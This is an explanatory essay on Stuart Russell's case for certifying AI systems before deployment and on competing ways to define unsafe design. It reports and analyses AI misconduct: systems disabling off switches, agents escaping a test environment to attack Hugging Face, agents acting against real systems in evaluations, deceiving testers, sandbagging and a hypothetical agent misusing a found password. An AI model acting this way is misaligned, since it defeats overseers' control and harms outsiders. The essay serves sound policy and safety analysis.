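# Unsafe AI system designs: standards, certification, policing and the prospect of a common norm against deploying them

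## Why do some researchers say certain AI designs should not be deployed at all?

Makers of dangerous products usually have to meet safety requirements before selling them. An aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate of airworthiness, and a drug company has to run trials. Artificial intelligence (AI) has developed largely without such rules. A number of researchers now argue that it needs them, and that some kinds of system should not be released at all. They object to the way engineers build these systems. A design is unsafe in this sense if it gives no adequate assurance that the system will stay within acceptable limits of harm, even if the system has behaved well so far. Deployment means using a system outside development and testing, whether its maker sells it, releases it or runs it inside the company.

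The most prominent of these researchers is Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the field's best-known textbook with Peter Norvig. He bases a legal claim about the burden of proof on a technical claim about objectives.

### The standard model

AI researchers early on took their definition of intelligence from philosophy and economics. By this definition, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the resulting engineering practice the "standard model". People supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route-finding program receives a destination and a cost function, and searches for the path that minimizes that function. A reinforcement learning system receives a numerical reward and learns, by trial and error,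 whatever behaviour collects the most reward over time. Control engineers, statisticians and economists work in much the same way, which is why Russell borrowed the term from physics.

Building a machine to optimise a fixed objective works as long as the objective is right. This is easy in chess, where people only want the program to reach checkmate. In most other settings, people rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and the machine will sacrifice whatever they leave out. Russell, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, a July 2023 statement to a US Senate subcommittee, calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and did not make an exception for his food. His real-world example is the software that selects posts and videos on social media. Companies train it to maximise clicks or viewing time, and he argues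 that it has learned to push people towards more extreme and therefore more predictable tastes. The evidence for this well-known example is limited. Russell cites theoretical analysis and simulations, and says that the companies' secrecy has prevented large experiments.

A badly stated objective would matter less if people could always stop the machine and correct it. But suppose a system's only objective is to deliver coffee, and it can predict the consequences of its own actions. A plan in which somebody switches it off halfway scores zero, because no coffee arrives. A plan that begins by disabling the switch scores higher, and nothing in the objective counts against it. 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach* quotes Russell as saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A system can behave this way without a survival instinct or malice,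 but it must be able to foresee its own shutdown and act to prevent it, which a navigation app cannot do. The danger therefore grows as systems become more capable, and on Russell's account better engineering of the same kind makes it worse.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit this account only in part. Engineers first train them to predict the next word of human text and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. Russell treats the first stage as imitation learning. Every word in the training text records a person's choice, and people choose words to achieve goals such as winning an argument, selling a car or persuading somebody to marry them. A network that learns to reproduce these choices may also learn the goal-seeking patterns behind them, and something in a conversation can then trigger one. Russell cites "Sydney", a pre-release version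 of GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine, which in February 2023 produced pages of declarations of love to a *New York Times* journalist, even though he kept changing the subject.

One conversation cannot show whether a system has a goal or has merely continued a romantic script, and Russell says only that models "may be" forming objectives. His firmer point is that when a designer writes the wrong objective, an engineer can read it and look for the mistake, whereas a language model's acquired goals, if it has any, lie somewhere among billions of numerical parameters that nobody knows how to read for this purpose.

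In 2026 he extended this concern to systems trained on human behaviour. Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* reports his argument that such systems may copy the human urge to stay alive, which would give them a second reason to resist shutdown, even without a well-defined objective. He also estimated that human-level general AI was perhaps one to four years away, though in 2022 he had denied that it was close. Events have given his concern some support. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face earlier in the year, and adds that systems from several laboratories have mounted cyberattacks on outsiders. In these cases the systems went well beyond their instructions, though not necessarily because of anything like self-preservation.

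Russell proposes instead a machine whose only task is to further human preferences. It has no fixed objective, starts out uncertain what people prefer, and learns from what they do and say. In the formal version, an assistance game, a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. The robot holds a probability distribution over the possible reward functions and updates it as the two interact. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. Suppose it assigns a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. Leaving the person free to stop it has an expected value of 6, because the person allows the good plan and blocks the bad one. In general, if U is the plan's unknown value, E[max(U, 0)] is never smaller than max(E[U],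 0), so the robot never gains by disabling its off switch, provided the person judges correctly. This is a demanding condition because people make mistakes, change their preferences and disagree with one another, all of which Russell lists as open research problems. In a footnote to his Senate testimony, he concedes that the technology is "far from sufficiently well developed" to serve as a template the law could require.

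InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from October, reports that Russell called perfect alignment between machines and people unattainable and regretted ever using the word "alignment". He was commenting on OpenAI's decision not to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over such concerns. The emphasis on uncertainty helps explain his remark. He wants developers to provide assurance that a system remains open to correction while it does not know human goals, rather than proof that it shares them.

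### The burden of proof

A legislature cannot mandate a safe design that does not yet exist, so Russell's testimony focuses on who must prove that a system is safe. He observes that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches, and says food safety experts assured him that sandwiches are regulated far more heavily than AI. In each case, the provider must show that the product meets stated safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it. Russell accepts that a product that cannot meet this requirement will not be deployed or sold.

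The burden of proof is a procedural matter for most products, but it decides whether a system that nobody can inspect can be sold. Under ordinary liability law, an injured person has to show that a product was defective, so the system stays on sale if nobody can show whether it is safe. Under Russell's principle, it would stay off the market because nobody can show that it is safe.

Russell admits that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would catch exactly the systems that threaten human survival. He instead proposes minimum conditions, which he calls necessary but not sufficient. A system must not copy itself, break into other computers or give guidance on biological weapons, and its provider must be able to shut down every copy. These conditions do not fully fit his principle, since the remedy in his testimony is to withdraw a system after it has misbehaved. More recently, Stellar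 Moments, summarising a question-and-answer session with him, reports that he wants approval before deployment instead of fines after harm, as with building inspections and aircraft engine tests.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which compared what was needed to the safety car that slows a Formula One race without stopping it. Russell told NDTV, in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that this amounted to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track", which a company crosses only when it has demonstrated the necessary safety properties. A slowdown gives developers more time without ensuring that it is enough, whereas certification makes them meet the safety requirements however long that takes. If testing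 a new aircraft takes more than a year, Russell wrote, then it takes more than a year. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), which summarises his reply in the *Guardian*, he nevertheless found much the same idea later in Amodei's essay, which says that models reaching a given level of capability must be certified against defined criteria. Russell would set the tolerable risk of losing control at about one in 100 million a year.

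However, a barrier at the point of release does not protect outsiders from systems that are still being tested. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* recounts that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a closed test environment. Russell seems to have moved towards earlier controls. AInauten, a news digest, summarises a June 2026 *Guardian* column of his as asking for licences before companies build frontier systems, as well as before they release them. This would cover systems in testing, but it would also bring research under licence.

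### Standards, certification, policing and norms

The phrase "regulating AI like aeroplanes" covers several activities that can succeed or fail separately. They are easier to see in the regulation of a simple product, such as an electric kettle.

A technical standard for kettles is a published document that might specify how much insulation the wiring needs and require the power to cut out when the kettle boils dry. Nobody has to follow it until a law or a contract makes it binding. In certification, an independent body tests a sample, confirms in writing that it meets the standard, and allows the maker to print a mark on the base. Policing deals with breaches of a rule, as when an inspector buys a kettle at a market stall, finds a forged mark and bad wiring, orders a recall and fines the importer. There is a norm against unmarked kettles if shopkeepers refuse to stock them even though no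 inspector has ever called, and manufacturers regard a rival that sells them as a disgrace to the trade. Among states and AI developers, a common norm would be a shared expectation that a certain kind of deployment is unacceptable, whether or not a treaty prohibits it.

Any of these can exist without the rest. A kettle may meet the standard but have no certificate, or it may carry a genuine certification mark after the factory has quietly switched to cheaper wire that doesn't meet the standard.

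In the session that Stellar Moments summarises, Russell cites household electricity as a precedent for certification. He recalls that early domestic wiring caused frequent fires and electrocutions, so insurers jointly founded the certification body Underwriters Laboratories, without which electricity would have spread far less easily. This history supports his view that certification can help an industry grow. It is weaker evidence that anyone can certify an AI system today, because the insurers could study past fires, whereas the harms that worry Russell most have produced no losses to study. He does not want to wait for such losses to occur.

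### Agreement and enforcement

Even if researchers found a design that deserved a certificate, Russell thinks two problems would remain: how to get broad agreement on design principles, and how to make sure that people deploy only systems that follow them.

He is the more hopeful about agreement. In his view, researchers would first have to agree on what a safe design looks like, so that governments had something concrete to adopt. He then expects economic interest to help, because a bad failure would damage the whole industry as well as the firm that caused it. He notes that phone makers already impose machine-checkable standards on the apps they carry. He adds in his testimony that every state has an interest in AI remaining safe and under human control, much as states shared an interest in phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

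Russell describes himself as "less sanguine" about enforcement, because somebody who wants to take over the world can remove the safety features and run the system anyway. He compares this to malicious software, which decades of effort have failed to suppress. In 2026 he was still telling the Estonian broadcaster ERR, in *TI pioneer*, that nobody can stop software from spreading and that any lock would have to be built into the chips.

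Agreement looks harder than it did in 2022, judging by what company heads have told Russell since then. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell calls this unprecedented in the history of capitalism but says it changes nothing by itself, because a company that held back its next system alone would lose its investors and its chief executive would lose the job. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman describes the position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm would prefer that all of them stop but does better by carrying on whatever the others do. One chief executive told Russell that governments would not step in before a Chernobyl-scale disaster, and regarded that as the best case.

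The argument of 2022 relied on the industry's common interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but firms that share this interest can still race towards one. Even firms that agree about the danger want assurance that their rivals will comply, and only some form of enforcement can provide it. The two problems are therefore less separate than Russell's essay made them look. Not everyone agrees about the danger, either. Russell told NDTV he was disappointed that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta takes a different view and that President Trump considers the whole story a hoax.

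### The case against prohibition

Many critics of Russell's programme do not oppose regulation itself. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, contrasts AI policy with the rules for drones. Experienced aviation engineers spent years studying what happens when a drone hits a passenger jet or falls on somebody's head, and their work led to dull, workable regulation. Greenwood then imagines that governments had instead paid clever young people to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at humans. The serious complaint behind the joke is that rules for a danger nobody has observed cannot be calibrated, and that they draw money and attention away from dangers people can study. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case more soberly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI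 to electricity and the internet, as a technology that may transform society, and object to treating it as something like a separate species. Their view supports safety rules like those for kettles, but not a general ban until someone proves AI safe.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) accepts that AI could kill on a large scale but sees no realistic way for it to wipe out humanity within the next three years at least. (The company Mechanize sponsored the post; he says his views are independent.) If he is right, a ban now is sure to have drawbacks, while the protection it offers against extinction is not needed yet.

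Russell answers that it is better to prepare early and have time to spare. In his testimony, he recalls that Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. The story shows how badly a confident expert can misjudge a technology, but it gives no reason to think that this particular fear is correct. Neither do current estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who works on the safety of Anthropic's models, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten, but that is a considered opinion, not a measured frequency. The charge of speculation has become weaker for less extreme harms. AI agents have already broken into other companies' computers, so a rule against deploying systems that do this can be justified without assuming any risk of extinction, and would pass Greenwood's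 test.

A prohibition would delay large benefits. In *If We Succeed*, Russell imagines general-purpose AI raising world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, enough to give everyone a respectable rich-country living standard. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the extra $674 trillion a year has a present value of about $13.5 quadrillion. That figure drops to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology arrives gradually over ten years, and to $6.8 quadrillion, about half, if it takes twenty. By the same arithmetic, a one-year wait costs roughly 5 per cent of the total. Counted purely in income, a year spent on certification would therefore be worthwhile if it removed a one-in-twenty chance of losing the whole gain, while a wait of decades would have to remove something closer to an even chance. Anyone who also counts the people who would die in a catastrophe will accept a far longer delay.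 But "so be it" doesn't specify how long a delay is acceptable, and an opponent can fairly ask how many years of forgone medicine and income it covers.

The remaining objection is that the rules may benefit the leading AI companies. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) supports a slowdown but considers it natural to suspect that these companies hope for "a cosy cartel, with captured regulators". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that firms that want to slow down can simply do so, and that their appeals to government are requests for protection from competition. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks why a few dominant firms in Silicon Valley should write the safety rules for the whole world. Safety requirements do tend to burden small companies more, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost.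 Russell replies that American restaurants need about ten permits, yet some 50,000 new ones open every year. But restaurant owners know how to pass a hygiene inspection, while no AI company yet knows how to give the demonstration Russell asks for.

Russell's better reply, made at the Hindustan Times summit, is that a barrier stops the leading firms first and so lets the others catch up with them on capabilities. Decker also expects the others to catch up if the leading companies pause, but worries that all of them will then take more risks, because only a firm with a lead and some market power can afford costly precautions. Each prediction holds under its own assumption. Decker assumes that the leading companies stop voluntarily while others continue, whereas Russell assumes a rule that binds every firm, so that the trailing firms meet the same barrier once they catch up.

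## Can "unsafe design" be written down as a rule?

Russell told the Senate that nobody can yet write a criterion that prohibits "just those systems that present an existential risk". The difficulty is in prohibiting only those systems, since a ban on computers would cover them all. A rule can fail either by allowing a dangerous system or by forbidding a harmless one. Russell adds that nobody can identify the earlier systems whose further development would lead to a dangerous one.

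Nuclear regulators can instead require every plant to follow an accepted design, but AI has no accepted design yet. Russell compares companies' current methods for chatbot safety to reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

Rule-writers have therefore settled for criteria that are easier to observe. Some proposals forbid an architecture. Others are based on a system's behaviour, its capabilities, how people use it, or the safeguards it lacks.

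### Architecture

The strictest proposal would ban a kind of system before anyone builds it. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell made it in *Science* in 2024, and it targets long-term planning agents (LTPAs), which can plan and act strategically over long periods. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, quotes the core of the rule: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". Governments would also tightly control the resources needed to build them.

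The ban covers building as well as deployment, on the grounds that nobody can test such a system safely. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, a tester has to give it an opportunity. A real opportunity makes the test itself dangerous, while a capable agent may notice a fake one and behave well. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes an even simpler way for an agent to pass, which is to act harmlessly until a fixed date that falls after its release.

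An investment firm might, for example, train an agent by trial and error to maximise the firm's wealth over ten years. If the agent were capable enough, it might increase that wealth more by deceiving the people who could interfere with it, and the rule would forbid the firm to build such an agent.

"Sufficiently capable" needs a measure. Cohen and his co-authors would count a system as dangerously capable if its developers trained it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". As Osogami points out, the only specific measure they suggest is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate for language models is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.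 This is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" and imposes extra duties, but below the 10²⁶ that another group of researchers recommends as a danger threshold. Osogami calls both thresholds arbitrary.

Any such threshold will forbid some harmless planners, such as a very large system that schedules thirty years of railway maintenance. It will also miss dangerous ones, because developers can add planning ability after training. For example, a modest model can search a tree of possible action sequences before choosing one, which adds nothing to its training compute. Counting run-time computation doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can store the results of one run and use them in the next, and several operators can run copies of the same agent without knowing about one another.

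Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person's involvement. Regulators would raise the limit gradually, allowing runs of T actions once they knew that runs of T − 1 actions carried very low risk. One advantage is that an agent's actions are easy to record, unlike the state of the world around it. But small risks accumulate, so if each additional action adds a risk of one in a million, a run of a thousand can carry a risk of one in a thousand. The proposal also assumes that developers can identify and exclude any single action that would be harmful in normal circumstances, which is doubtful when one action can be a bank transfer or the launch of a long program.

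### Behaviour

Most of Russell's minimum conditions concern what a system does. His rule is that a system "that exhibits unacceptable behavior should be withdrawn from the market immediately". He wants to rule out some behaviours for safety's sake, such as self-replication, but his list also includes defaming real people. He suggests a further rule against revealing secrets that were in the training data.

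This approach is attractive because nobody has to understand how the system works. An agent that breaks into another firm's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, has broken the rule whatever the cause. Russell also expects such rules to push developers to research how to make their systems predictable and controllable.

Read strictly, the list forbids far too much. According to Russell, ChatGPT falsely said that a court had convicted an Australian mayor of paying bribes. Language models in general sometimes invent facts, and a single proven libel would be enough to take any chatbot off the market. The ban on self-replication is also too broad. Businesses routinely start extra copies of a program when the workload rises, and there is nothing wrong with an agent doing this on instruction. The rule would have to forbid only replication "without authorisation", and someone would then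 have to define authorisation.

The rule also misses whatever a system has not done yet, though testing can reveal some of this before release. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026) reports that Russell told a Paris conference in February 2026 that policymakers should already be acting on how systems behave in tests. He was concerned about agents escaping, or plotting to escape, human control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a July report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

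If breaches during testing count, the behaviour rule can stop a system before deployment. But developers then have a reason to test less thoroughly, since thorough testing will find more breaches. A clean test record is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave once deployed if the agent can recognise a test.

### Capability

AI companies have written their own limits in frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a developer starts by asking which capabilities it would be unprepared to handle safely if its models showed them today. Each answer becomes a threshold. Under the complete rule, if a model reaches capability C, the company must have safeguard S in place or stop development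 or deployment. The rule therefore permits a dangerous capability as long as the safeguards match it.

Few companies have written the complete rule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because AI risk management is young, but a company that matched whichever peer did best on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

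All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is unclear who has the final say. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so if they all lowered their standards together, none would be in breach.

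These scores involve judgement, and they are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct. A company may do more or less than it has promised. But the documents are the right thing to grade when the question is whether anyone has managed to write down a limit, and few of them would let an outsider determine whether a company had exceeded its own limit.

Even an exact threshold would misclassify some models. A limit on hacking ability would also cover a model that a hospital's security staff could use to find holes in their own network. A list of dangerous capabilities omits any that nobody thought of, and most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A model might also conceal an ability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

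### Use

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits practices such as selling, putting into service or using AI systems for social scoring, or for inferring the emotions of employees and students without a medical or safety reason. It also prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus, added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The added bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

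The same software can thus be legal or illegal depending on whom it analyses. A call centre may not analyse its employees' voices for signs of anger, but this ban does not stop it from analysing its customers' voices. The ban can also cover benign uses. A device that helps an autistic employee read colleagues' moods would seem to be banned unless it qualifies for the medical exception.

Most governments that have written AI prohibitions have also aimed them at how systems are used. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, including the EU, prohibitions concern what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They conclude that enforcement "waits on harm". This is slightly too strong for the EU's Article 5, since an authority can act against an emotion-recognition product before anyone buys it. But if an agent's owner has an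 innocent purpose, there is no prohibited use, even if the agent then breaks into somebody's computer.

### Missing safeguards

The last approach specifies what a system must have. Russell took the termination obligation from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy published in 2018. It requires a provider to build in a "demonstrably effective mechanism" for shutting down the system, any copies and any "derived active artefacts", meaning things the system has created that are still running. The provider must use the mechanism under certain conditions, such as self-replication. A customer-service agent would fail this requirement if its provider could shut down the main program but not the copies the agent had started on rented servers.

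Support for this kind of requirement extends beyond Russell and his co-authors. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles. Its steering committee included Russell, Bengio, leading Chinese computer scientists such as Andrew Yao, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The principles are not law, and agreeing that systems should be interruptible does not settle how well the off switch must work.

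Read literally, the termination obligation would forbid every open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), because the provider cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. That may be a mistake or the purpose of the rule, depending on how dangerous the model is. Stopping a system can also cause harm, for instance when it is balancing an electricity grid, so the rule would need to require a safe way of stopping.

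It also lets some dangerous systems through. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent may have a perfect off switch, but switching it off doesn't undo the explanation it has already given. The word "demonstrably" is also a problem for very capable systems, because showing that a switch works on an agent that might resist requires giving the agent a chance to resist. The same problem led Cohen and his co-authors to propose a ban.

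### One agent under five rules

Suppose a restaurant equipment wholesaler hands its purchasing to an AI agent. The agent reads and sends email from the purchasing department's account, pays suppliers up to €20,000 at a time, and writes and runs programs on the company's servers. The company has told it to cut purchasing costs by a tenth within a year. Russell told the senators in 2023 that AI systems could already send email, buy goods and services online, and hire people.

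| Rule | What an inspector would check | Result for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Long-term planning and training compute | Depends on the model underneath and the threshold |
| Behaviour | The record of what it has done | Allowed until it does something on the list |
| Capability | The developer's test results | Allowed below the threshold, and above it with extra safeguards |
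| Use | The purpose | Allowed |
| Missing safeguard | The shutdown mechanism | Forbidden until the provider can stop everything the agent has started |

The one-year goal makes the agent look like a long-term planner. If it runs on a model the size of Llama 3.1, a ban that starts at 10²⁵ operations would forbid it but one that starts at 10²⁶ would not, even though the agent would do the same work in both cases.

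Capability tests go wrong for a different reason. They are finished before customers decide what the model can access, and a mediocre model with access to a bank account can do more damage than a brilliant one without it. The developer may check whether the model can break into a well-defended network, but the agent at the wholesaler already has the passwords.

Suppose that in March the agent finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in and reads the prices that a competitor pays. This would probably count as an intrusion under Russell's list, so the system would have to come off the market. The same system was legal a day earlier, when it already had the tendency to use any password it found. Article 5 would still not apply, because purchasing is not a prohibited practice. Its ban on deception might apply if the agent lied to suppliers, but only if the lies caused or were likely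 to cause significant harm.

The agent violates the termination obligation earlier, because it has written a small program that reorders and pays for stock every night, and this program keeps running after the wholesaler switches the agent off. The provider can easily fix this by making everything the agent writes run under an account that the same switch disables, though no switch can recover money the agent has already spent.

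These results differ because each rule applies to a different thing at a different time. Cohen and his co-authors direct their rule at the company that trains a model, whereas Article 5 also binds the wholesaler that uses it. None of the rules directly addresses the combination of email, money and code that makes this agent risky. A proposal recorded in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (December 2025) comes closer. At a closed discussion among 76 experts in London, some wanted to bar advanced models from large financial or cloud computing services, so that the models could not acquire resources for goals of their own. Whether this covers a €20,000 payment limit depends on the meaning of "large". Participants also doubted that the restriction would hold, because a capable model could find a back door or persuade a person to act for it, as the purchasing agent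 could try to do with anyone in its address book.

Osogami's limit on consecutive actions would apply whatever the agent was buying. If the limit were 50 and the agent took 2,000 actions a night, someone would have to approve its work 40 times a night, and would probably soon start approving it without reading it.

The termination obligation is the best candidate for a minimum requirement on all agents because it applies before anything goes wrong and gives the provider something specific to fix. However, it would not have stopped this agent from using the supplier's password.

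### Can a model be unsafe in itself?

In their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model cannot be judged safe or unsafe on its own. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model that receives a request for a persuasive email cannot detect whether the sender works in marketing or in fraud, and the text may be the same in both cases. The email becomes phishing because of the link the fraudster adds and the people who receive it, neither of which is available to the model. Training the model to refuse every such request would mostly obstruct honest users, so Narayanan and Kapoor want to put most defences elsewhere, for instance in email filters.

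Specialists in risk assessment partly agree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes model capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A cyberattack also requires a motivated attacker and a poorly defended target, so a better score on a hacking test does not translate directly into more damage. The purchasing agent supports the same point, since most of its power comes from the wholesaler's passwords.

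A defender of design rules can accept all this and still want them. Whether a kettle injures anyone also depends on context, such as how close it is to a bath, but regulators can still sensibly specify its insulation. They set requirements for what the manufacturer controls, taking foreseeable use into account.

The phishing argument relies on the same text being harmless in other hands, but some outputs, such as sexual imagery of children, have no innocent use. Schwab and colleagues point out that training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate such imagery, and that every product built on the model inherits its capabilities. The developer is also better placed to fix the problem than the thousands of businesses that later use the model.

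Also, in the phishing example, a person supplies the bad intention and the model only writes the text. An agent, by contrast, chooses many of its own steps and can change its circumstances as it goes, as the purchasing agent did when it found a password. In the UK institute's nineteen cases, agents were unsafe even though the people testing them wanted only to measure their capabilities.

The objection succeeds against a ban that rests only on a model's test score. It is much weaker against the termination obligation, which covers a whole system, including the servers, accounts and staff around the model. Rules about "unsafe design" are therefore easier to defend when they apply to whole systems.

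### What counts as "meaningful uplift"?

Many capability thresholds, especially those for biological weapons, depend on the phrase "meaningful uplift". Uplift is how much AI raises someone's chance of success. Jackson and colleagues say the phrase identifies the right area of concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Suppose access to a model raises a novice's chance of completing a difficult laboratory step from 2 to 4 per cent. One company could call this meaningful because the chance has doubled, and another could dismiss it as a rise of only two percentage points, without either breaking its own framework.

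Stelling and colleagues made much the same complaint about "severe" and "acceptable". The two papers are not fully independent, because Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI worked on both. But the wording of the frameworks is public, and it supports the complaint.

Legislators have tried to be more exact. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, a risk qualifies if it could "plausibly contribute" to such an event. The law defines the size of the disaster precisely but is vague about how likely the disaster must be and how much the AI must contribute to it.

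Measuring uplift would help, but it requires a comparison with people who work without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to find as AI spreads into ordinary work. Researchers may have to recruit participants for controlled studies, because real incidents will no longer show what people could have done unaided. Benchmarks cannot replace this comparison, since they are most useful for showing that a capability exists and provide little evidence of how likely anyone is to use it or with what result. Experts can estimate the missing figures, but they also need data to calibrate their estimates.

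Some risk modellers would replace the vague terms with an estimated probability that a threat exceeds a stated level of harm. Their calculations quickly become complicated because any two uncertain quantities might be correlated. A model with five such quantities has ten pairs to consider, and one with ten has 45. Most current models assume all the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

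## How safe is safe enough, and can testing show it?

Risk modellers who want probabilities in place of words like "severe" are following older industries, whose regulators have used such numbers for decades.

### Limits for aircraft and nuclear plants

On a large passenger aircraft, any failure likely to cause a crash with many deaths must be "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both take this to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. According to EASA's guidance, the figure is based on past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, so they allowed all the systems together to cause one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft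 has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, a number EASA admits is arbitrary, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion.

Nuclear regulators measure safety by different outcomes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for the chance of damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also looks at deaths. Its upper level for the chance of an accident at a site killing 100 or more people is one in 100,000 a year, and its objective is one in ten million a year.

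Engineers calculate these probabilities because they cannot wait long enough to observe them. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts start from the accident, such as a melted core, and work back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If cooling fails only when two pumps both break, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking in a year, the calculation gives one in a million. Multiplying is valid only if the pumps fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and five cores have melted (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. The American benchmark never applied to the Soviet or Japanese plants, but the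 gap between it and the observed rate is a reason to be cautious about calculated figures.

The method also requires engineers to list the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can write such a list for general-purpose AI, which works in open-ended settings and can produce wrong answers that look right. The EU's code of practice for such models nevertheless calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by companies, but it does not define the term, and specialists have not agreed on what it means.

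### Russell's factor of 10 to 50 million

In February 2026 Russell told a meeting in New Delhi that AI misses the nuclear standard "by a factor of 10 to 50 million". According to Mint (2026), he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year. He compared this with the 10 to 20 per cent risk of extinction that some AI companies state publicly, and the 60 or 70 per cent that some of their engineers had mentioned to him.

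These numbers are inconsistent. A 10 per cent risk is one million times as large as one in ten million, and a 50 per cent risk is five million times as large. Russell's factor is correct only if the limit is one in 100 million, the figure he has proposed elsewhere for losing control of AI. Even then, the top of his range corresponds to a 50 per cent risk, lower than the engineers' estimates. The word "must" is also too strong for Britain, where one in ten million is an objective and the upper level is a hundred times higher.

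The comparison is also between a total probability and a yearly rate. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years, a total of 10 per cent is about 1 per cent a year, and a total of 50 per cent is about 6.7 per cent a year. Those rates are about 1 million to 6.7 million times one in 100 million, and about 100,000 to 670,000 times one in ten million.

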